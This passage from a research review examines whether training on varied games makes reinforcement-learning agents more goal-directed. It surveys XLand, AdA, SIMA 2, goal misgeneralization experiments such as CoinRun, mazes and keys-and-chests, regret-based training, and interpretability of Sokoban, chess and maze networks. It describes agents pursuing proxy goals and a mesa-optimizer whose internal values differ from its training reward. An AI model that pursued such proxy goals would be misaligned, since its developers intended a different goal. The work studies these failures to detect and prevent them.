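With more training, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself. Against very early copies, it dominated more.

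This behaviour could be instrumental, since staying out of other players' way would help with almost any XLand goal. It probably increased reward in training, where strong opponents could punish an agent for getting into a fight. But in the test, avoiding the other player required no longer trip, since the spheres were equally far away, and it gained the agent little. A habit would therefore produce the same result as a calculated means to an end. An even simpler explanation is a growing preference for purple, since the test used only one world and the contested sphere was yellow. Swapping the colours could rule this out, and moving the uncontested sphere further away would show how much reward the agent would give up to avoid a conflict.

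Other behaviour looks more like habit. The agent would use its gadget to remove any player holding an object relevant to its own goal, whatever that player was trying to do. Removing rivals is useful for many goals, but the agent also wasted time removing players who were harmless.

An agent could produce the Chicken results without any preference for power. Cooperating always gives a reward of 1, while dominating gives 2 if the other player gives way and 0 if it doesn't. Dominating is therefore the better choice only if the other player gives way more than half the time. A barely trained copy may well do so because it is slow or clumsy, whereas an equally capable player is more likely to resist. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation needs two capable players, which would also explain the pattern.

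The saved copies trained for different lengths of time but on the same range of games. An agent trained for just as long on a single competitive game might therefore show the same trends.

### AdA and repeated attempts

An agent that fails at an unfamiliar game may not be pursuing the goal, or it may not know how the game works. Letting it try again helps to separate these explanations. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) tested AdA, DeepMind's next XLand agent, this way.

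The version of XLand used to train AdA adds rules that transform objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. When the rules are hidden, the agent has to discover them, and combining the wrong objects can destroy one it needs. AdA attempts each task over several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also receives its most recent reward as an input.

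Extra trials raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA first tried different combinations, some of which led to dead ends. Once it had found the solution, it gathered the right objects more and more efficiently. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA and the people improved at similar rates, although the people reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training.

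AdA's improvement suggests that many of its early failures came from ignorance of the rules. Once it knew them, it used that knowledge to pursue the goal, as goal-directedness requires. Its experiments are also instrumental in a modest sense, because they gain information that helps in later trials. But the information concerns only the current task, and AdA's memory clears before the next one. Training also rewarded experimentation directly, by giving AdA up to six attempts at each task.

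Bauer and colleagues trained AdA networks of the same size on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. The larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, and the gain was greater for a larger network. This is evidence that training on a wider range of games makes agents better at adapting, but the experiment did not measure how consistently they pursued their goals.

A version of AdA trained partly on cooperative games also learned to work with a copy of itself. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the copies divided the work, and recordings of some games show them doing so. The scores alone don't establish this, because two competent players can finish sooner without coordinating.

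### SIMA 2 in commercial video games

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial video games and takes instructions in ordinary language, whereas the XLand agent receives its goals in an artificial code. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe the agent as a significant step towards "active, goal-directed interaction".

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. It receives an instruction and video of the screen, but has no access to the game's internal data. It replies in text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. For instance, when a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

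SIMA 2 learned mainly from recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of these recordings. SIMA 2 then practised tasks that software could check automatically. Without this training, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in these environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. It remained weaker at combat and gathering resources.

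Bolton and colleagues kept two games, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, out of training to test how well these skills transferred. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, against two for SIMA 1. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks, so the tests were hard. Bolton and colleagues warn against comparing people directly with SIMA 2, because people more often ran out of time, while SIMA 2 more often explored badly.

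SIMA 2 had not practised controlling Minecraft, but Gemini, the model it is built on, had already learned a good deal about the game from its original training. ASKA, which first went on sale in June 2024, is a better test of how SIMA 2 plays an unfamiliar game.

SIMA 2's training also taught it to drop a goal once the task is complete. Its training examples include periods of doing nothing after a task, and some tests fail an agent that keeps acting for too long. This makes sense for an assistant that has to wait for its next instruction, but it is the opposite of training an agent to pursue a standing goal.

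### Tasks that another model sets

SIMA 2 can also practise without human instructions. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. Part of the score is for directedness, meaning the agent avoids unnecessary actions, so this procedure explicitly rewards one sign of goal-directed behaviour.

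Bolton and colleagues first tried this on a fixed list of ASKA tasks. At first, SIMA 2 reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but by the end it reached it on all of them. Its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience. However, the same model scored both the practice and the final attempts, so part of what SIMA 2 learned may have been how to get high scores from that model.

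A second experiment avoids this problem. After practising tasks Gemini had proposed, SIMA 2 got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings and built a shelter within an hour. A person gave it instructions along the way.

In SIMA 2's "self-improvement", the system as a whole generates its own practice, but the agent does not choose its own goals. It attempts tasks chosen by a separate model, which researchers had prompted to concentrate on skills needed for progress in the game.

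The same procedure works in Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a description. After practising in generated cities, SIMA 2 improved at most of its tasks in generated natural landscapes, mainly finding its way to particular objects. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces a later version of the model with sound and more advanced physics.

SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks, especially those that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached the goal. Its memory is short, because it has to respond quickly, and it has trouble with precise control and complex scenes. Some of its longest runs depended on outside direction. A person guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-based adventure game. In other demonstrations, Gemini Pro kept track of the overall aim and sent SIMA 2 one instruction at a time, so the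 long-term coherence came mostly from Gemini Pro.

### Newer agents in 2026

Many agents now play a range of games, but succeeding in an unfamiliar one is still hard. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark paper for such agents, notes that Lumine transfers between 3D open worlds with extra training for each game. A survey by Luo and colleagues cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised an agent's success on milestones in two new side quests from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6%. The survey classes this as generalization to new tasks in a familiar game, not transfer to an unfamiliar one. *NitroGen* does transfer to unfamiliar games, but it takes no goal as an input, so researchers can't give it XLand's goal-switch test.

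The clearest advance is in how long a system can keep working towards one goal. *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures* (Claudel, 2026) reports that four agents running on Gemini 4 finished Minecraft without human help. They divided the work and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The game was set to easy, and the agents acted by writing programs instead of pressing keys, without seeing the screen. They wrote 2,783 programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, at an estimated cost of $520.

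The agents acted by writing programs, which let them avoid the vision and control problems that limit SIMA 2. They also had the advantage of playing a game that people have written a great deal about. Even so, the four agents together kept to one goal they had been given for more than a day, through hundreds of setbacks, whereas an XLand game lasts two minutes. It is unclear from this result how much of the persistence came from the models and how much from the software that ran them.

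## Training experiments that vary the range of games

Training experiments isolate the effect of breadth better than comparisons between existing systems do, because researchers change only the variety of a network's training levels and observe which goal it then pursues. Most of these experiments study goal misgeneralization, and they vary the levels within a game more often than the games themselves.

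### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

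In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. This experiment was the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the idea.

That report says the agent went to the coin's original location, but a further test suggests otherwise. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Like DreamerV3, the agent had an actor and a critic. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The actor had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, so the agent's mistaken goal was not quite a single goal.

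An agent can be highly goal-directed while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with scripted paths through a grid, estimating the probability that each path came from pursuing some goal rather than from a fixed set of reactions. The probability was 0.9999 both for a player that walked to the goal's old position and for one that found its new position. It was 0.07 for a player that knew only one memorized route and otherwise moved at random. By this measure, more varied training could correct an agent's goal without making the agent more goal-directed.

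### How much variety was enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many. The agent still learned the wrong goal when the coin was always at the end of the level. It scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, which suggests it was only hitting coins by accident. But when the training coins could lie anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

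A modest change in the coin's position fixed the problem after a vast increase in the number of levels had not. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so their results aren't perfectly comparable, but Shah and colleagues kept their own algorithm fixed when they found the effect of coin position.

Agents trained on too few levels tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail on other levels. Varied layouts teach skills that transfer to new levels, but an agent can use those skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization.

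### Mazes, keys and chests

In another of their experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Training with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner helped somewhat, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the agent could not rely on location. It learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was not clearly a mistake, because the training had never established whether colour or shape mattered.

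In the third variant, which concerns instrumental behaviour, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

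A habit formed when keys were scarce explains this behavior more simply than a drive to acquire resources does, though the behavior could look like such a drive, as it could when the language model picked up a useless key.

### Average score and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses mathematically why a few unusual levels make such a difference. It compares an intended goal with a *proxy*, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short of the best score on the intended goal by more than some amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy is also perfect for the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β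 of the levels the agent meets later.

Standard training optimizes for the average score but rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it may produce any policy whose average score is within some tolerance ε of the best.

Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that a policy that pursues the proxy loses one point on each of them and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so a training process that tolerates a loss of 0.02 cannot rule it out. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing, the same policy will lose an average of 0.9 points.

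The general theorem, for scores between 0 and 1, is that if α ≤ ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in the later levels and loses more than βC on average. So training may produce such a policy, though the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and the agent is trained to reduce that shortfall. If the agent pursued the proxy in the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the average loss would be 1 instead of 0.01, above the tolerance of 0.02.

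Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best score on any mix of later levels that were also available to the adversary. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level it is in.

Minimizing regret is different from maximizing the worst score. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy scores 0, so the regret is also 0. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore doesn't favor that maze, but one that minimizes the score does. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against a score-minimizing adversary, about 80% of the levels it stored in most training runs were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

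The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that continued learning on levels with moved coins and generalized correctly to collecting the coin. It needed access to those levels but received no reward information there.

### Finding the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training for average score needed roughly these shares to avoid goal misgeneralization:

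| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

For comparison, the researchers trained agents against adversaries that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuse them. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method worked with 1% distinguishing levels. The most successful version, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. When it could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, even 0.001%.

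Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score, which can be worked out in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from past attempts. The distinguishing levels in that game contain few chests, so agents seldom get a high score by luck, and the adversary underestimates their regret.

An adversary that only replays levels can't prevent goal misgeneralization if none of those levels is distinguishing. ACCEL could, but only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese.

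Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually corrected the agent's goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, ordinary training did not achieve in 1.5 billion steps what most of the regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

The percentages in the table depend partly on how the agent's input encodes positions. In Cheese on a Dish, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input encoded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares.

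### Why the proxy comes first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked how an agent learned a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner without interior walls. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner about a third of the time and in a random place otherwise. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it could on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last stage.

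The agent therefore learned the proxy first, even though the cheese's position was random in most levels. Variety affected whether the agent had enough incentive to move beyond the proxy.

Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealized learner, they show that a simple policy with higher regret can win at first, until the learner has seen about *n* games, where

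n / ln n = extra complexity of the better policy / reduction in average regret

Suppose the extra complexity is 10 and the simple policy loses one point on each distinguishing level. If 10% of levels are distinguishing, the right-hand side is 10 / 0.1 = 100, and the learner switches after about 650 games. If only 1% are distinguishing, it switches after about 9,100 games. Real training may not follow this formula, and exactly how it relates to the idealized learner is an open question. But in the experiments, regret fell in sudden steps while measured complexity rose, as the theory predicts.

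### Preferences that training did not specify

The experiments described so far test whether an agent learned the intended goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined whether agents have consistent preferences where training had not specified any. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find one object and then a second. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, in 100 mazes per pair.

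Brown and Young measured coherence by giving each object a score, much like a chess rating, based on some of an agent's choices. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, even though each agent had learned to find at most two objects. The 90% figure pools agents with one and two training goals, so it does not show whether the second goal increased coherence.

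The second goal affected what the agents pursued. Agents that had trained on more distinct colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. This is some evidence that preferences can outlast the task that produced them. Unlike the XLand agent, these agents received no input specifying their current goal, so they had to store it in their weights.

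If the second object shared a colour or shape with the first, the agent relied more on the shared feature and learned less about the new one. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could substantially change the agent's final preferences.

Predicting which feature an agent will favour is also hard. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but the agent in the earlier maze experiment chose the yellow gem over the diagonal line. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent, so other systems may form different preferences.

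### Which variety matters

Longer training games can sometimes supply the missing variety. In a small game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained in 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always present, continued to favour shields in 200-step games after destroying all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step games. The 100-step games were long enough to include periods without monsters, when shields were useless, so the agent needed no new maps or rules.

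Training can also lack variety in the other players. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than a player that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck. In this case, skilfully pursuing the wrong goal was worse than acting incompetently. One proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, so that following them is not always right.

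Broad experience may teach an agent how its environment works without teaching it what to pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about Richens and Everitt's causal-model proof, which takes the agent's goal as given. If two substantially different goals fit the training equally well, an agent can understand its environment correctly and still pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

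Training on varied games helps an agent learn the intended goal when some of the games reward that goal but not the alternatives. Adding chess and Go to CoinRun's training would leave the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, so the agent could still succeed by running right. Adding ten platform games with their rewards on the right might strengthen that tendency. XLand's generated tasks separate goals better, because different goals are rewarded in similar surroundings and the agent is told which goal applies.

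Designers may not know which alternative goals they need to rule out. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training and that it is hard to anticipate which will matter. Even a thousand games could share such a feature. If every game displayed a number that rose whenever the player did well, "win the game" and "make the number rise" would earn the same reward in all of them.

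All these experiments used small or simplified environments, and the researchers designed many of them to produce goal misgeneralization, so they do not show how common it is in practice. Each agent also trained on only one game, so the effect of adding whole games is untested. A direct test could train three copies of a network on the same total number of levels. One would play only CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end, another would also play other games with rewards at the right-hand end, and the third would play CoinRun and other games with rewards elsewhere. If only the third learned to collect a moved coin, the benefit would come from separating the goal of getting the reward from the goal of reaching the right-hand end, not from the number of games.

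## Evidence from inside game-playing networks

The training experiments inferred an agent's goal from where it went. That behaviour can't show whether the agent plans a route or just reacts to each screen. Some researchers have therefore looked at the numbers a network computes while choosing a move. Most have studied networks that play a single game.

### Probes and interventions

A neural network turns its input into a move through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as where a box will go next. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the probe might be computing the answer from simpler information. To check, researchers train the same probe on the raw board or on the activations of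 a network with random weights. It should do much worse there if the trained network had computed the answer.

An *intervention* changes a network's activations while it is running and tests whether its behaviour changes to match. This is stronger evidence than finding information in the activations, because a network can carry information it doesn't use.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Probes could read both the agent's and the boxes' future directions from the network's activations, but the network seemed to choose its moves mainly using the boxes' directions. The probe for the agent's directions had an F1 score of 72% (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms). When the researchers edited the activations so that this probe would predict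 a different direction, the agent's next move changed to match in only 7% of cases. The probe for the boxes' directions had an F1 score of 86%, and the same kind of edit worked in 49% of cases.

Interventions can also mislead. A large edit may put the network in a state it never reaches in play, where it acts nearly at random, so careful researchers also test random edits of a similar size for comparison.

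### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that has no search procedure and no separate world model. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan.

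Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent trained on a box-pushing game plans by examining its network's activations. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The network keeps 32 activations per layer for each square of the board. Probes given only these activations predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board.

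When the predictions for all the squares are drawn as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point it towards the first step of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way:

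| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit works partly by blocking the short route, so we would expect the agent to avoid that route. But the edit specifies only the start of the alternative, and the network generated the rest.

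These levels were simple and made by hand. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got the 49% success rate mentioned above, partly because the network often didn't follow an edit that would have pushed a box where it would get stuck. When they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. When they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This is good evidence of goal-directedness, since the agent returned to its goal after a disturbance that training had not prepared it for.

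### Walking in circles to gain time

If the network improves its plan step by step, extra time should make the plan better. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, and its plan became a steadily better prediction of what it later did. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when its plans became readable.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

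The agent also gives itself more time to compute by walking in circles. It sometimes does this without touching a box, usually in the first few steps of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles and tested whether they served to allow more computation. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these replaced much of the circling with standing still. A few cycles may still be accidental.

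Computing time is useful for almost any goal, so pacing to gain it is instrumental behaviour, even though the agent is a narrow player. Training would produce this behaviour because finishing a level earns 10 points and five steps of pacing lose only 0.5, so pacing raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than five percentage points. Training thus rewarded the pacing fairly directly, and the agent gains time only for the level it is playing.

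### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these store paths. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Planning then works roughly like this:

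1. Some of the network's weights detect boxes and targets, and activate the path channels next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They turn a corner mainly when the path can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
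4. If two paths lead away from the same box, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other.

Wiping the memory in the 59 path channels cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the channels directly worked better than editing through probes, especially for the agent's own movements (53% against 21%). The earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

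The weights that extend a path encode where each move leads, so this agent learned part of a world model, even though the world-model theorem does not cover agents with only one goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an agentic *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They add that its internal values differ from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, so a long path should be valued less than a short one, but the path activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path joins up first. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two paths.

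Whether this counts as search is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They later treated the strength of a path as a rough value. Either way, the network plans, but only for one type of problem. After the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths, it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. But its goal is built into the weights that start paths at targets, and it has no input through which anyone could give it a different goal.

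### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known early evidence of this kind came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead to future moves when it picks a move in a single pass.

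"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. It dropped those that a weaker version of the Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and kept only those that Leela itself solved, which left about 22,500. It then ran three tests about the "third move", the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

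The first test used *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered version into the original. In one of the later layers, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the network's preference for the correct move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most damaging unrelated square had a much smaller effect.

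The second test concerned an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. It often moved information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to below 18%. In the third test, a probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

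Together, these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but the selection of puzzles limits how far they generalize. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

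In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network processes some information about the fifth and even the seventh move ahead, though the seventh seems to be close to its limit. The network also considers more than one line of play, and altering squares that mattered to one line often made it switch to another. But the look-ahead mechanism varies a great deal with the type of position. The attention head that mattered most in positions with sacrifices had little effect in several other types.

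### Winning moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the three tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They first worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, stopping at an intermediate layer gave the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Some of these puzzles involve checkmate in two.

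The network had found the winning line but did not play it. A correct move in a middle layer could be luck, but the signs of look-ahead were also present. The probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and blocking the flow of information from that move still reduced the network's preference for the right answer.

Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safety. They tested this by editing the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

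The late layers improve play overall, and the last one alone raises the network's playing strength by about 600 rating points. Caution is sensible in most games, but the network also plays cautiously in rare positions where caution makes it miss a win.

Part of Leela's network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network's choices therefore contradicted its own evaluations, which shows that a player trained only on chess can be incoherent. The network also falls short of full goal-directedness in these positions, since it has the ability to find the win and doesn't use it. Given enough tree search, however, the full program finds the winning moves.

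The finding also limits what we can conclude from discovering a planning mechanism in a network, because the mechanism may work without determining which move the network plays.

### A maze network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse-and-cheese agents from the goal misgeneralization experiments. During its training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. They examined what the agent did when the cheese was elsewhere, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge.

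The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and often headed for the corner in the others. Its choice was not random, since three distance measurements predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the length of the walk, as if the agent were more attracted to nearby cheese regardless of the walls in between.

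The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

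Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues could also weaken the agent's attraction to cheese by subtracting the change that cheese causes in the network's activations. A similar edit strengthened its attraction to the corner, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. But the reverse edits had little effect. Adding the cheese signal did not make the agent seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner signal did not keep it away from the corner.

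They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Someone who doubts that goals can be measured objectively could redescribe this as a single complicated goal, such as "reach the cheese if it looks near, and otherwise go to the corner". The edits are some evidence against that description, because they changed one tendency and left the other working. In either case, training on one game with one reward did not give this agent one simple goal, so a narrow player can be less coherent than its training reward would suggest.

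### Planning without breadth, and the missing comparison

The Sokoban, chess and maze networks each learned a single game, and at least the first two look ahead, so planning doesn't require competence across many games. Sokoban seems to encourage planning because one hasty push can make a level unsolvable, and chess because some sacrifices make sense only several moves later. Training did vary greatly within each game, with about 900,000 levels for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a similar agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

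These findings don't show whether competence across many games makes a network more goal-directed. To find out, researchers would have to inspect networks that had learned to pursue goals in many games, and very few studies have done anything similar. Researchers could see XLand's value estimates only because its designers built a module to produce them.

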